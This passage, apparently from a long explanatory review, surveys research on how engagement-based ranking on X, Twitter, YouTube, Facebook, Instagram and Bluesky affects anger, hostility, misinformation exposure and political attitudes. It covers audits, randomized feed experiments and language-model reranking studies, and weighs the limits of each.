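The penalties have shrunk relative to a like, but this does not mean that X now tolerates more offensive posts. As JOPR explains, X gives rare actions large weights because their predicted probabilities are tiny, and those probabilities now come from a different model. X has also moved some of the filtering out of the weights. According to Mick, a Grok-based check labels posts that fish for replies. In X's code, predicted replies to such posts no longer count, although the final switch is not public. If X labels a post as an insult aimed at someone, it keeps the post out of the main feeds of people who don't follow its author. The code also contains a 70% penalty, switched off, that X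 calls "negativity". It applies to strangers' posts with more than seven reposts per hundred likes, so X's engineers seem to have found, or at least suspected, that a high ratio of reposts to likes is a sign of hostile content.

Musk announced two more changes in October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said anyone can run parts of the August release, but commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out that nobody can confirm the released code is what X runs.

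Changing the weights may do little about falsehood. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* rebuilt the 2023 ranker in a simulation based on tweets from the 2024 election. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for those linking to unreliable sites and 46% for those linking to reliable ones. The unreliable tweets got more of their engagement from quick actions such as likes and retweets. In a weighted sum, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies, and adjusting the weights either barely changed the advantage of unreliable tweets or increased it. The advantage shrank when the simulated ranker held a tweet back until it was likely to draw a minimum number of replies and quotes.

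The paper treats a reply as a sign of thought because replying takes more effort than liking. Facebook had a similar idea about comments, and X has had to build a detector for posts that beg for replies. A rule that required replies would give people who post false stories a reason to provoke them, and a simulation based on those people's past behaviour cannot show how well they would succeed.

### Reasons to count something else

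Companies also use signals other than engagement, and they have a commercial reason to. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham and colleagues drew on published company results and a workshop of people from industry and universities. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases user retention, which helps explain why nearly every large platform does it. They also found that platforms can increase retention further by adding other signals, such as estimates of a post's quality and surveys about particular posts. YouTube, for instance, asks some viewers to rate videos they have watched and trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings.

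This fits with the experiment that hid toxic posts if such posts increase use in the short term but reduce it later. An ugly argument can keep someone on the site tonight and make them slightly less likely to open the app next month. A company that judges each ranking change by a two-week test would see the first effect and mostly miss the second. Quality signals help it account for the slower effect without waiting months for each result.

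A platform that wants users to return has a commercial reason to add a survey if the survey predicts returning, but it has no such reason to act on harms that users don't notice or don't mind, such as a false story they enjoyed. Cunningham and colleagues also report that ranking changes seldom shift broad attitudes such as polarization enough for an ordinary company experiment to detect. So even a company that cared about polarization would usually have little evidence for choosing between two versions of its feed, while it would have figures for clicks and time spent within a week.

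## Audits that compare ranked feeds with a baseline

Ranking affects which posts get liked and shared, so researchers measure amplification with audits rather than from counts of likes and shares. An audit collects two lists of posts for the same user at the same moment, one chosen by the algorithm and one by a simpler rule. Because both lists are for the same person, the difference between them cannot come from differences between users, such as some being angrier than others.

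Researchers either recruit volunteers, whose browser extensions copy their feeds, or run their own accounts. Volunteers have real histories, but researchers can't vary a volunteer's age to see whether the feed changes. Morosini and colleagues could do this because they used artificial accounts on X. They created 80 accounts for each of 14 characters and varied the age, gender or location that X could see, while each character behaved the same way. Averaged over all the characters, these changes made almost no difference. They did seem to matter for some characters, in different directions, so an audit of one type of user may be a poor guide to others.

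### Twitter's ranked timeline in 2023

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited the timelines of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

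| Measure | Ranked minus chronological, in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
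| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The standard deviations here describe the spread of ratings in the chronological timeline, not the spread of people's general attitudes, so the −0.17 for feelings about the other side is not comparable with the 0.03 SD change in affective polarization from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Someone can feel a little worse about Republicans just after reading a tweet, and that feeling can fade within hours.

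Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 46% were hostile to the other side and 62% expressed anger, compared with 38% and 52% in the chronological timeline. So the algorithm made political Twitter angrier, but most of the anger was there without it. The audit cannot show how much of that anger came from people who had learned what the algorithm rewards.

The ranked timeline also raised the share of political tweets that came from the reader's political opponents, from 11% to 16%. The share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%. This does not fit the popular idea that ranking isolates people among those who agree with them.

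The last two rows of the table address a possible defence of engagement-based ranking, that people simply like angry tweets. Participants wanted the ranked timeline's political tweets less than those the chronological timeline would have shown them, even though Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline. Time spent was therefore a poor measure of what participants said they wanted from political tweets. This doesn't prove that the ranking worked against their real wishes, because people may tell a survey what they think they ought to want.

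Milli and colleagues then constructed a hypothetical timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each of a participant's twenty or so tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

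A small change to the method avoided much of this. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find more civil tweets from the other side that people would be happy to read.

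The participants came from an online panel and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The pattern was the same when GPT-4, rather than the participants, rated the tweets, so it doesn't depend on readers being easily offended. A more serious limitation is that the audit can't separate the effect of adding strangers' tweets from the effect of reordering the feed.

### Which accounts gained

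Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same data to find out whose tweets the algorithm favoured. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of these 376 people had each account in their feeds. Elon Musk appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. Right-wing commentators such as Jack Posobiec also appeared in more ranked feeds than chronological ones. The Associated Press appeared in 40 fewer ranked feeds than chronological ones, and the *New York Times* in 33 fewer.

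Right-leaning accounts did better than left-leaning ones overall. To find out why, the researchers used Google's Gemini language model to flag tweets that stirred up conflict. It flagged an average of 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets, 22% of a left-leaning account's and 12% of a neutral one's. The researchers also recorded which accounts Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying the company. Accounts that stirred up conflict or had Musk's attention gained visibility. After accounting for these and other features, the researchers found that right-leaning accounts gained no more than neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones.

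On this evidence, the algorithm may not have promoted accounts because they were right-wing. Even so, right-leaning accounts appeared in Democrats' ranked feeds about twice as often as expected from the accounts those users followed.

The paper does not call its findings causal, and for the finding about Musk, cause and effect could be reversed. Musk presumably read a ranked feed too, and may have replied to certain accounts because the algorithm was already promoting them. The news agencies' losses are also partly due to the chronological baseline, where news outlets appear often because they post all day.

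### Posts that conflict with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, came closer to isolating the effect of ordering. They collected both feeds from 715 American X users in September and October 2024, but looked only at posts from accounts that each person followed, to see which ones the algorithm was more likely to promote.

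They described the posts using 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, from a standard list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed, and participants reported how much they held each value. The researchers could then compare each person's own ordering of the 19 values with the ordering implied by a set of posts. A correlation of 1 means that the two orderings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

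| Posts compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm then tended to promote posts that did not. Across all participants, the correlation for promoted posts was weak, at −0.15, and for Republicans it was close to zero in both studies.

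Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they replied to a more mixed set, and some of those replies were presumably arguments. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's formula gave them far more weight than likes. A Democrat who kept arguing with posts about tradition would therefore be shown more of them.

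Stanford's news article *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* generalizes this to claim that users engage more with content they disagree with. The paper's figures do not support that, because likes and reposts made up more than nine-tenths of the engagement and were less common on content users disagreed with.

The evidence on replies is also thin. The researchers had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, so if 6.8% of the reactions were replies, there were about 65, which is very few for comparing Democrats with Republicans across 19 values. The party gap may also have a simpler explanation. The algorithm tended to promote posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and to demote posts about caring and the protection of nature. That ordering would probably suit the average Republican better even if nobody had replied to anything. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm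 Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that more research was needed to explain the gap, and that X might simply have more right-wing content.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, offered better support for the explanation. Responding to the article, he wrote that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke people into angry responses. He wrote that in July 2026 X gave predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. (The August weights for friends' and other people's posts differ by 15, so the boost may have been 15 points rather than a factor of 15.) If his account is accurate, it is stronger evidence than 65 replies, because X changed the weight and observed the result. But Bier gave no data, and a former executive has some reason to describe the problem as solved.

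A post can conflict with someone's values without being extreme. For an environmentalist, a cheerful post about a military parade is misaligned but mild. This audit therefore supports the idea that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, but it is only indirect evidence that X amplifies hostility.

### Unreliable sources and false claims

None of these audits checked whether posts were true. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, the simulation of X's 2023 ranker, comes closer by comparing tweets that link to unreliable and reliable sites. Its title is a little misleading, because on the real platform the average tweet linking to an unreliable site got only about a third as many views as the average tweet linking to a reliable one. The paper claims that tweets linking to unreliable sites spread further than they would under a scoring formula that X has never used.

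The researchers tried 2,083 sets of weights. About three-quarters of them shifted exposure towards the unreliable tweets, but the weights that X published in August 2026 made no significant difference. The alternative formula, which sets a minimum for predicted replies and quotes, cut the unreliable tweets' share of exposure by up to about 8% relative to its previous level.

That modest gain did not extend to false claims. The researchers looked at 805 tweets that contributors to Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, had marked as misleading. These tweets depended less on likes and retweets than similar tweets without a note, so the new formula would have demoted them slightly less. In a second test, on 400 tweets whose claims a language model had rated, the formula also did not demote misleading tweets more than others. Predicted engagement seems to contain little information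 about whether a statement is true, however a platform combines the predictions.

### YouTube and the viewer's own choices

Early audits of YouTube seemed to confirm the fear that recommendations lead people to extremes. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of this work, describes a program that followed recommendations from videos about martial arts and tiny houses to conspiracy theories. This result shows that such a path existed, but not how many viewers took it.

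Later audits found a smaller shift towards extreme content. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon and colleagues trained artificial accounts on political videos, then had them follow successive recommendations. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average video went from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the most right-wing ones. Both groups started near the ends of the scale and moved only slightly further out.

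Neither kind of audit shows what a real person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They used the viewing histories of 125 people from a large American panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that all four started with identical histories. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, with one choosing the top sidebar suggestion, one a random sidebar suggestion and one a random homepage suggestion.

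The accounts that followed recommendations were shown videos that were less partisan than those the real person had chosen. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist videos and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In another test, accounts switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

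This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was moving moderate people to the far right in the early 2020s. It doesn't cover the period before 2019, the year YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. The data also covered only desktop computers, and the automated accounts did months' worth of viewing in two or three days.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a different baseline from the audits of Twitter, so their finding need not contradict those audits. As an invented example, suppose a man would choose 40 far-right videos out of his next 100, but would see 25 if he followed recommendations, while a new visitor to YouTube would see 2. The recommendations are moderating compared with his own choices, but they contain more than twelve times as much far-right material as a newcomer would see. The comparison with his own choices suits the question of whether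 he or YouTube is driving his viewing. The comparison with a newcomer is better for asking whether YouTube should be offering him 25 such videos at all.

Earlier recommendations may also have led the viewer to some of the 40 videos and shaped his taste for them. The experiment treats everything the real viewers did as their own preference, so it probably understates the algorithm's influence.

### A small average and a heavy tail

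*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on exposure to false and extremist content and concluded that most people see little of it. Around the 2016 American election, untrustworthy websites received about 6% of visits to news sites. In late 2020, fewer than one in ten YouTube viewers saw a video from an extremist channel, and 0.4% of the site's recommendations led to one. Large view counts are often a small share of everything people see. For example, the 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had a total of 776 million views, which was 0.04% of all views.

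A few people account for most of this small amount of exposure. About 1% of Twitter users received 80% of the exposure to links from dubious sites around the 2016 election. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for 80% of the exposure to extremist channels.

Average exposure can be low even when some people see a great deal. Suppose 1,000 users see 5,000 dubious links in a month, an average of five each. If ten of them see 4,000 of the links, those ten see 400 each, and the other 990 see about one each. If a change in ranking then increases everyone's exposure by 10%, a typical user sees one more dubious link every ten months, which is unlikely to matter, but each of the ten heavy users sees 40 more every month.

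Both sides of the public argument can therefore quote accurate figures. The typical user's single link should reassure people worried about mass persuasion, but it is less reassuring for those worried about violence or harassment, which take only a few people to commit. For this reason, Budak and colleagues recommend that platforms measure and report exposure among the heaviest users.

Audits of ordinary users include too few heavy viewers to show how a ranking algorithm treats them. A random sample of 806 people would contain only about eight from the top 1%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately selected heavy viewers and found that recommendations were more moderate than those viewers' own choices. Budak and colleagues rely partly on that result when they argue that public debate blames algorithms too much and audience demand too little. They add that heavy viewers of extremist channels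 often subscribe to them or arrive through links from other sites. In one earlier study, 41% of views of far-right videos followed a link from outside YouTube. Another 36% came directly after a different YouTube video, so recommendations may have contributed to those views.

Their conclusion also covers only some kinds of extreme content. The studies in the review mostly count visits to untrustworthy websites and extremist channels, and nearly all of the evidence comes from the United States and western Europe. Hostility is far more common than either. In Milli's sample, more than a third of political tweets were hostile to the other side even in the chronological timeline, and Twitter's algorithm raised that share by roughly 8 points. A rise of that size in dubious links would be astonishing in an average user's feed. Many of the hostile tweets may have come from accounts that no list of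 extremists would include.

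## Experiments that switch the ranking algorithm on or off

The audits of Twitter recorded how people felt just after reading a tweet. To find out whether a ranked feed has a more lasting effect, researchers have to assign people to feeds at random, keep them on those feeds for weeks and then survey them. They have done this on Facebook and Instagram, on X, and on Bluesky, a smaller service similar to X. The feeds changed considerably each time, but users' political attitudes mostly did not, except in one half of the X experiment.

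### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American election campaign, academics ran a series of experiments with Meta, then called Facebook. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior…* (2023), Guess and colleagues describe an experiment that moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

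People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Facebook's ranking therefore seems to have shown people more uncivil posts but fewer posts from untrustworthy sources, at least in late 2020.

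After three months, the groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, in how polarized their views on issues were, or in political knowledge.

Two other experiments in the series each changed one feature of the ranked feed and kept the rest. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news…* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Those people saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about the news, presumably because reshares had brought them accurate stories as well as dubious ones. Their political attitudes did not change detectably.

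*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users. For some of them, the researchers cut posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. These users saw more posts from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The researchers found no detectable change in any of the eight attitudes they had planned to measure, including affective polarization, ratings of the candidates and belief in false claims.

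In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) challenged one of these results. After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper showed that these emergency changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which was the comparison feed in the first experiment. Readers might therefore have concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, when the experiment had partly measured the emergency version.

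This is a serious problem for the finding about untrustworthy sources. It matters less for the finding about attitudes, because the experiment had been running for more than a month when Facebook made the changes, and a feed with less misinformation than usual is still a ranked feed. But switching off the ordinary algorithm might have affected attitudes more, and the experiment cannot rule that out because no participant had the ordinary algorithm for the whole three months.

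All three experiments also took something away from people who had used the ranked feed for years. If the algorithm had already changed their opinions, or which accounts they followed, a few months without it might not undo those changes.

### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test switching the ranking algorithm both on and off because X lets users choose their feed. They ran the experiment without X's involvement, recruiting active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks.

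The final survey had 4,965 respondents, split between two experiments. About 1,200 had started on the chronological feed, and the researchers switched the algorithm on for roughly half of them. The other 3,760 or so had started on the ranked feed, and the researchers switched the algorithm off for roughly half of them.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Of those switched to the ranked feed, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common among those switched (41%) than among those who stayed (33%).

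Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by 0.02 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This half of the study had three times as many people as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization.

The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. Gauthier and colleagues warn that they had too few participants to test this reliably. If this pattern is real, the parties moved slightly further apart on these issues without feeling any colder towards each other.

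Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts each of them would see in either feed. The researchers used a language model to classify these posts and see what had changed in the feeds.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
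| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

After adjusting for differences between users, the ranked feed had 27% more posts from activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. Conservative posts increased by much less in absolute terms, about three posts in every hundred. It is hard to say which of these changes moved people's opinions. Someone who reads less ordinary reporting and more activism might change their mind even if the balance between left and right stayed the same. The categories don't measure extremity, so the experiment shows that a ranked feed can shift opinions in one direction, but not that it makes them more extreme.

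Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why only switching the algorithm on had an effect. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists, and there was none for liberal accounts. Once someone follows an activist, that activist's posts also appear in the chronological feed. In a small sample, people who had been switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not.

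People who had long used the ranked feed had presumably followed such accounts already, and they did not unfollow them when the researchers switched the algorithm off. This could also explain the result on Facebook, where participants had used a ranked feed for years. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment in which people left Facebook did reduce political polarization. People who leave the platform also stop seeing the accounts they follow, which changing the feed does not ensure.

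The explanation fits, but nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The people who gained new accounts had initially chosen a different feed from the people who kept old ones. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups might also differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control, that could make them react differently to the same posts.

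Opinions might also persist once formed, regardless of which accounts people follow. An experiment could separate these explanations by switching the algorithm on for a few months, then switching it off and removing the newly followed accounts for a random half of participants. If both halves kept their new opinions, the followed accounts would not be the reason the opinions lasted.

The result applies to X in 2023, before Elon Musk publicly endorsed Trump and X moved to its Grok-based ranker. Musk's ownership may not fully explain the tilt, because Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. A ranked feed with a different political balance might move opinions the other way, or not at all.

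### Three custom feeds on Bluesky

On Meta's platforms and on X, the researchers had to work with whatever algorithm the company was using. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built their own for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

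The engagement-based feed started with popular posts and favoured those similar to posts the user had engaged with before. The second feed was chronological. Unlike the chronological feeds in the X studies, it drew on posts from across the platform, so it was close to a random sample of Bluesky. The third feed, called "diversified extremity", started with the same engaging posts and then re-scored the political ones. It lowered the scores of those rated as toxic by a classifier or written by people who had posted more than five times that day, and raised the scores of those rated as constructive.

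The engagement-based feed amplified posts that were moral, emotional or about social groups. Brady, Doyle and colleagues found that it contained 5% more of these posts, counted as one category, than the chronological feed before the election and 23% more afterwards. The largest increases before the election were about 37%, for moral outrage and political posts, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. After the election, the engagement-based feed contained 79% more moral outrage and 57% more political content.

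Toxic posts rose less, by 13% to 17%. About 6% of all Bluesky posts were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from the lead researcher's business school. At that rate, a 17% increase means about seven toxic posts in every hundred instead of six.

At the peak, 15.8% of posts from accounts the user did not follow were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from accounts they did follow. This suggests that a good part of the toxicity in ranked feeds comes from adding strangers' posts, not just from reordering posts.

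### What Bluesky users thought was normal

Brady, Doyle and colleagues had predicted that people who saw more hostile posts would think hostility was more common and more acceptable. The earlier experiments in a simulated social network had found something similar. This idea matters for the argument that ranking teaches people to post more extreme things.

On the real platform, the results went the other way. Each week, participants estimated how acceptable other people found it to post toxic political content, on a scale from −50 to 50. The researchers compared these estimates with what participants themselves said was acceptable. On average, people with the chronological feed were close to the truth. People with the engagement-based feed gave estimates about 5 points lower, so they underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts. A quotation in Northwestern University's release states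 this finding backwards. William Brady, who led the study, suggested to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often attract criticism, which readers take as a sign of disapproval.

That may be right, but the team came up with it after seeing the results. Showing people the same toxic posts with and without the angry replies would test it.

Estimates of how common toxic posts are were even further from the prediction. According to the tables in the study's supplement, people with the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic content by about 33 percentage points before the election. People with the engagement-based feed, who saw more of it, overestimated it by about 4 points less. The supplement describes similar results for a combined measure as lower accuracy, but when everyone's estimates are far too high, a lower estimate is closer to the truth. People probably already had a very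 exaggerated idea of how toxic the platform was, which the choice of feed hardly changed.

One prediction did hold up. After the election, people with the engagement-based feed thought that Democrats and Republicans disliked each other more, by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points out of 100. Their own positions on abortion, guns, immigration and other issues did not become more extreme; the differences were mostly within a point on a 100-point scale, and none was significant.

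### How much the Bluesky study can rule out

The researchers also found no significant change in how often people liked, shared or wrote hostile or emotional posts, but such behaviour was rare. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. According to the study's published peer reviews, for most kinds of content the researchers could rule out only falls of more than about 50–70% and rises of more than about 100–175%. The study could therefore easily have missed a 50% increase in people's likelihood of engaging with such posts.

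People also logged in about equally often with all three feeds, but the instructions required them to log in twice a day. The login counts are therefore weak evidence of how often people would have logged in by choice, and they add little support for Northwestern University's headline finding that the redesigned feed cut toxic content without hurting enjoyment.

After the election, people with the redesigned feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did, although they rated the posts as slightly less enjoyable. The redesigned feed also had 6–7% fewer group-related, moral and emotional posts combined, and its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic content.

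The feed's formula penalizes toxicity, so some of the fall in toxic posts was built in. One referee thought that measuring this fall was closer to checking that the software worked than to testing a theory. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the feed evens out users' voices without any top-down decision about content, but that describes only the rule on frequent posters, not the toxicity penalty.

The feed was less successful at promoting constructive posts, and contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed. The researchers traced this to two causes. About a tenth of the posts that the classifier rated as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based feed promoted. The limit on frequent posters also removed some people who wrote a lot of reasoned political commentary.

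### Why attitudes move less than feeds

Some of these null results may just be due to small samples. A common rule of thumb is that an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations.

| True effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 400 |
| 0.12 SD | 1,100 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,400 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,800 |

Researchers need fewer participants if they ask people the same questions before and after, because each person's earlier answer accounts for much of the variation in later answers. Even so, a referee of the Bluesky study warned at the planning stage that it was too small to detect changes in how people feel about the other party. The referee cited an experiment by Levy with 17,635 participants, which found an effect of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, one of the larger effects in this research. The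 team then made perceptions of hostility a main outcome instead of participants' own hostility.

The X experiment had about 600 people in each of the groups that showed an effect, a small sample for detecting an effect of 0.12 SD. When a fairly small study gets a significant result, its estimate tends to be too high, so the true effect may well be nearer the bottom of the confidence interval. The Meta experiments were much larger, so their null results are better evidence that changing the feed for three months has little effect on how people feel about the parties.

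The results also depend on what researchers measure. People's feelings about each party have usually been stable for decades, but they may have no firm view on a new criminal investigation or a foreign president. Gauthier and colleagues included opinions on current events for this reason, and those were the opinions that changed.

A measure of polarization can also miss a shift that everyone shares. Suppose Democrats average 30 on a scale of conservatism and Republicans 70, and a feed moves both groups up by 3 points. The gap is still 40, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would report no effect. A shared shift can't fully explain the Meta results, because ratings of the candidates did not change either.

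Another limit is how much political content people see in their feeds. During a presidential campaign, most people also get political information from television, family and friends. Nyhan and colleagues report that political news was only a small part of what people saw on Facebook in 2020, so even a large percentage change in it may be a small change in what someone reads overall.

Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more concentrated exposure in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site they built to look like YouTube, with real YouTube videos. Some people got recommendations slanted towards one side, and others got a balanced selection. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's views about policy.

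This is good evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations can quickly change someone's politics. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of viewing, a limit reflected in the paper's title. Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who say algorithms cause polarization. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, published a year later, provides some of that proof for opinions on current issues, but not for hostility between the parties.

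### Effects that reach people outside the experiment

Comparing participants with each other misses the changes Clementson describes in what everyone posts. It also misses effects that spread from person to person. If someone with the ranked feed becomes angrier and argues at dinner with someone on the chronological feed, both may end up angrier, and the measured difference between them shrinks.

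The samples are also too small to show rare effects. Suppose a ranking algorithm led one user in a thousand to start harassing people. That would be 50,000 people on a platform with 50 million users, but a group of 600 would probably include one or none, and a survey of the group's opinions would show no difference.

A platform could measure some of this by changing the feed for whole clusters of friends, or whole towns, rather than for scattered individuals. Influence between people who know each other would then show up as a difference between clusters. This would require far more participants, because people in the same town resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of strangers. It would also miss most of the effect on well-known accounts, because their audiences are spread across the country and a different feed in a few towns would give them little reason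 to change what they post.

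## Experiments in which a language model reorders the feed

Switching people to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much politics they see and how many posts come from strangers. A newer technique lets researchers move only posts with particular content, without the platform's permission. Participants install a browser extension, a small program that runs inside their browser. When they open their feed, the extension intercepts the batch of posts the platform has sent and passes the text to the researchers' server. A language model scores each post, the server reorders the batch, and the extension displays the result. The feed takes up to about three seconds longer to load but otherwise looks normal.

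### Moving hostile political posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) first described their experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* and published it in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, they recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and 1,256 completed the ten-day study. For the first three days, everyone kept their usual feed.

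GPT-3.5 judged whether each political post expressed each of eight attitudes: dislike of the other party's supporters, unwillingness to have contact with them, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, a biased view of politically disputed facts, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, and support for political violence. The researchers flagged any post in which it found at least four. Before they changed the feeds, about a third of the posts people viewed were political and a third of those were flagged, which is roughly one in ten of all posts viewed.

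In the first experiment, the server moved flagged posts down the feeds of a random half of the 727 participants. It moved each post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in fifth place with a score of 4 dropped 200 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so few people would have scrolled that far. Exposure to flagged posts fell by 91%. In the second experiment, the server added flagged posts to the feeds of a random half of the 529 participants. It took these from posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning. Exposure rose by 23%.

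People who saw fewer flagged posts for a week ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are stronger evidence, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

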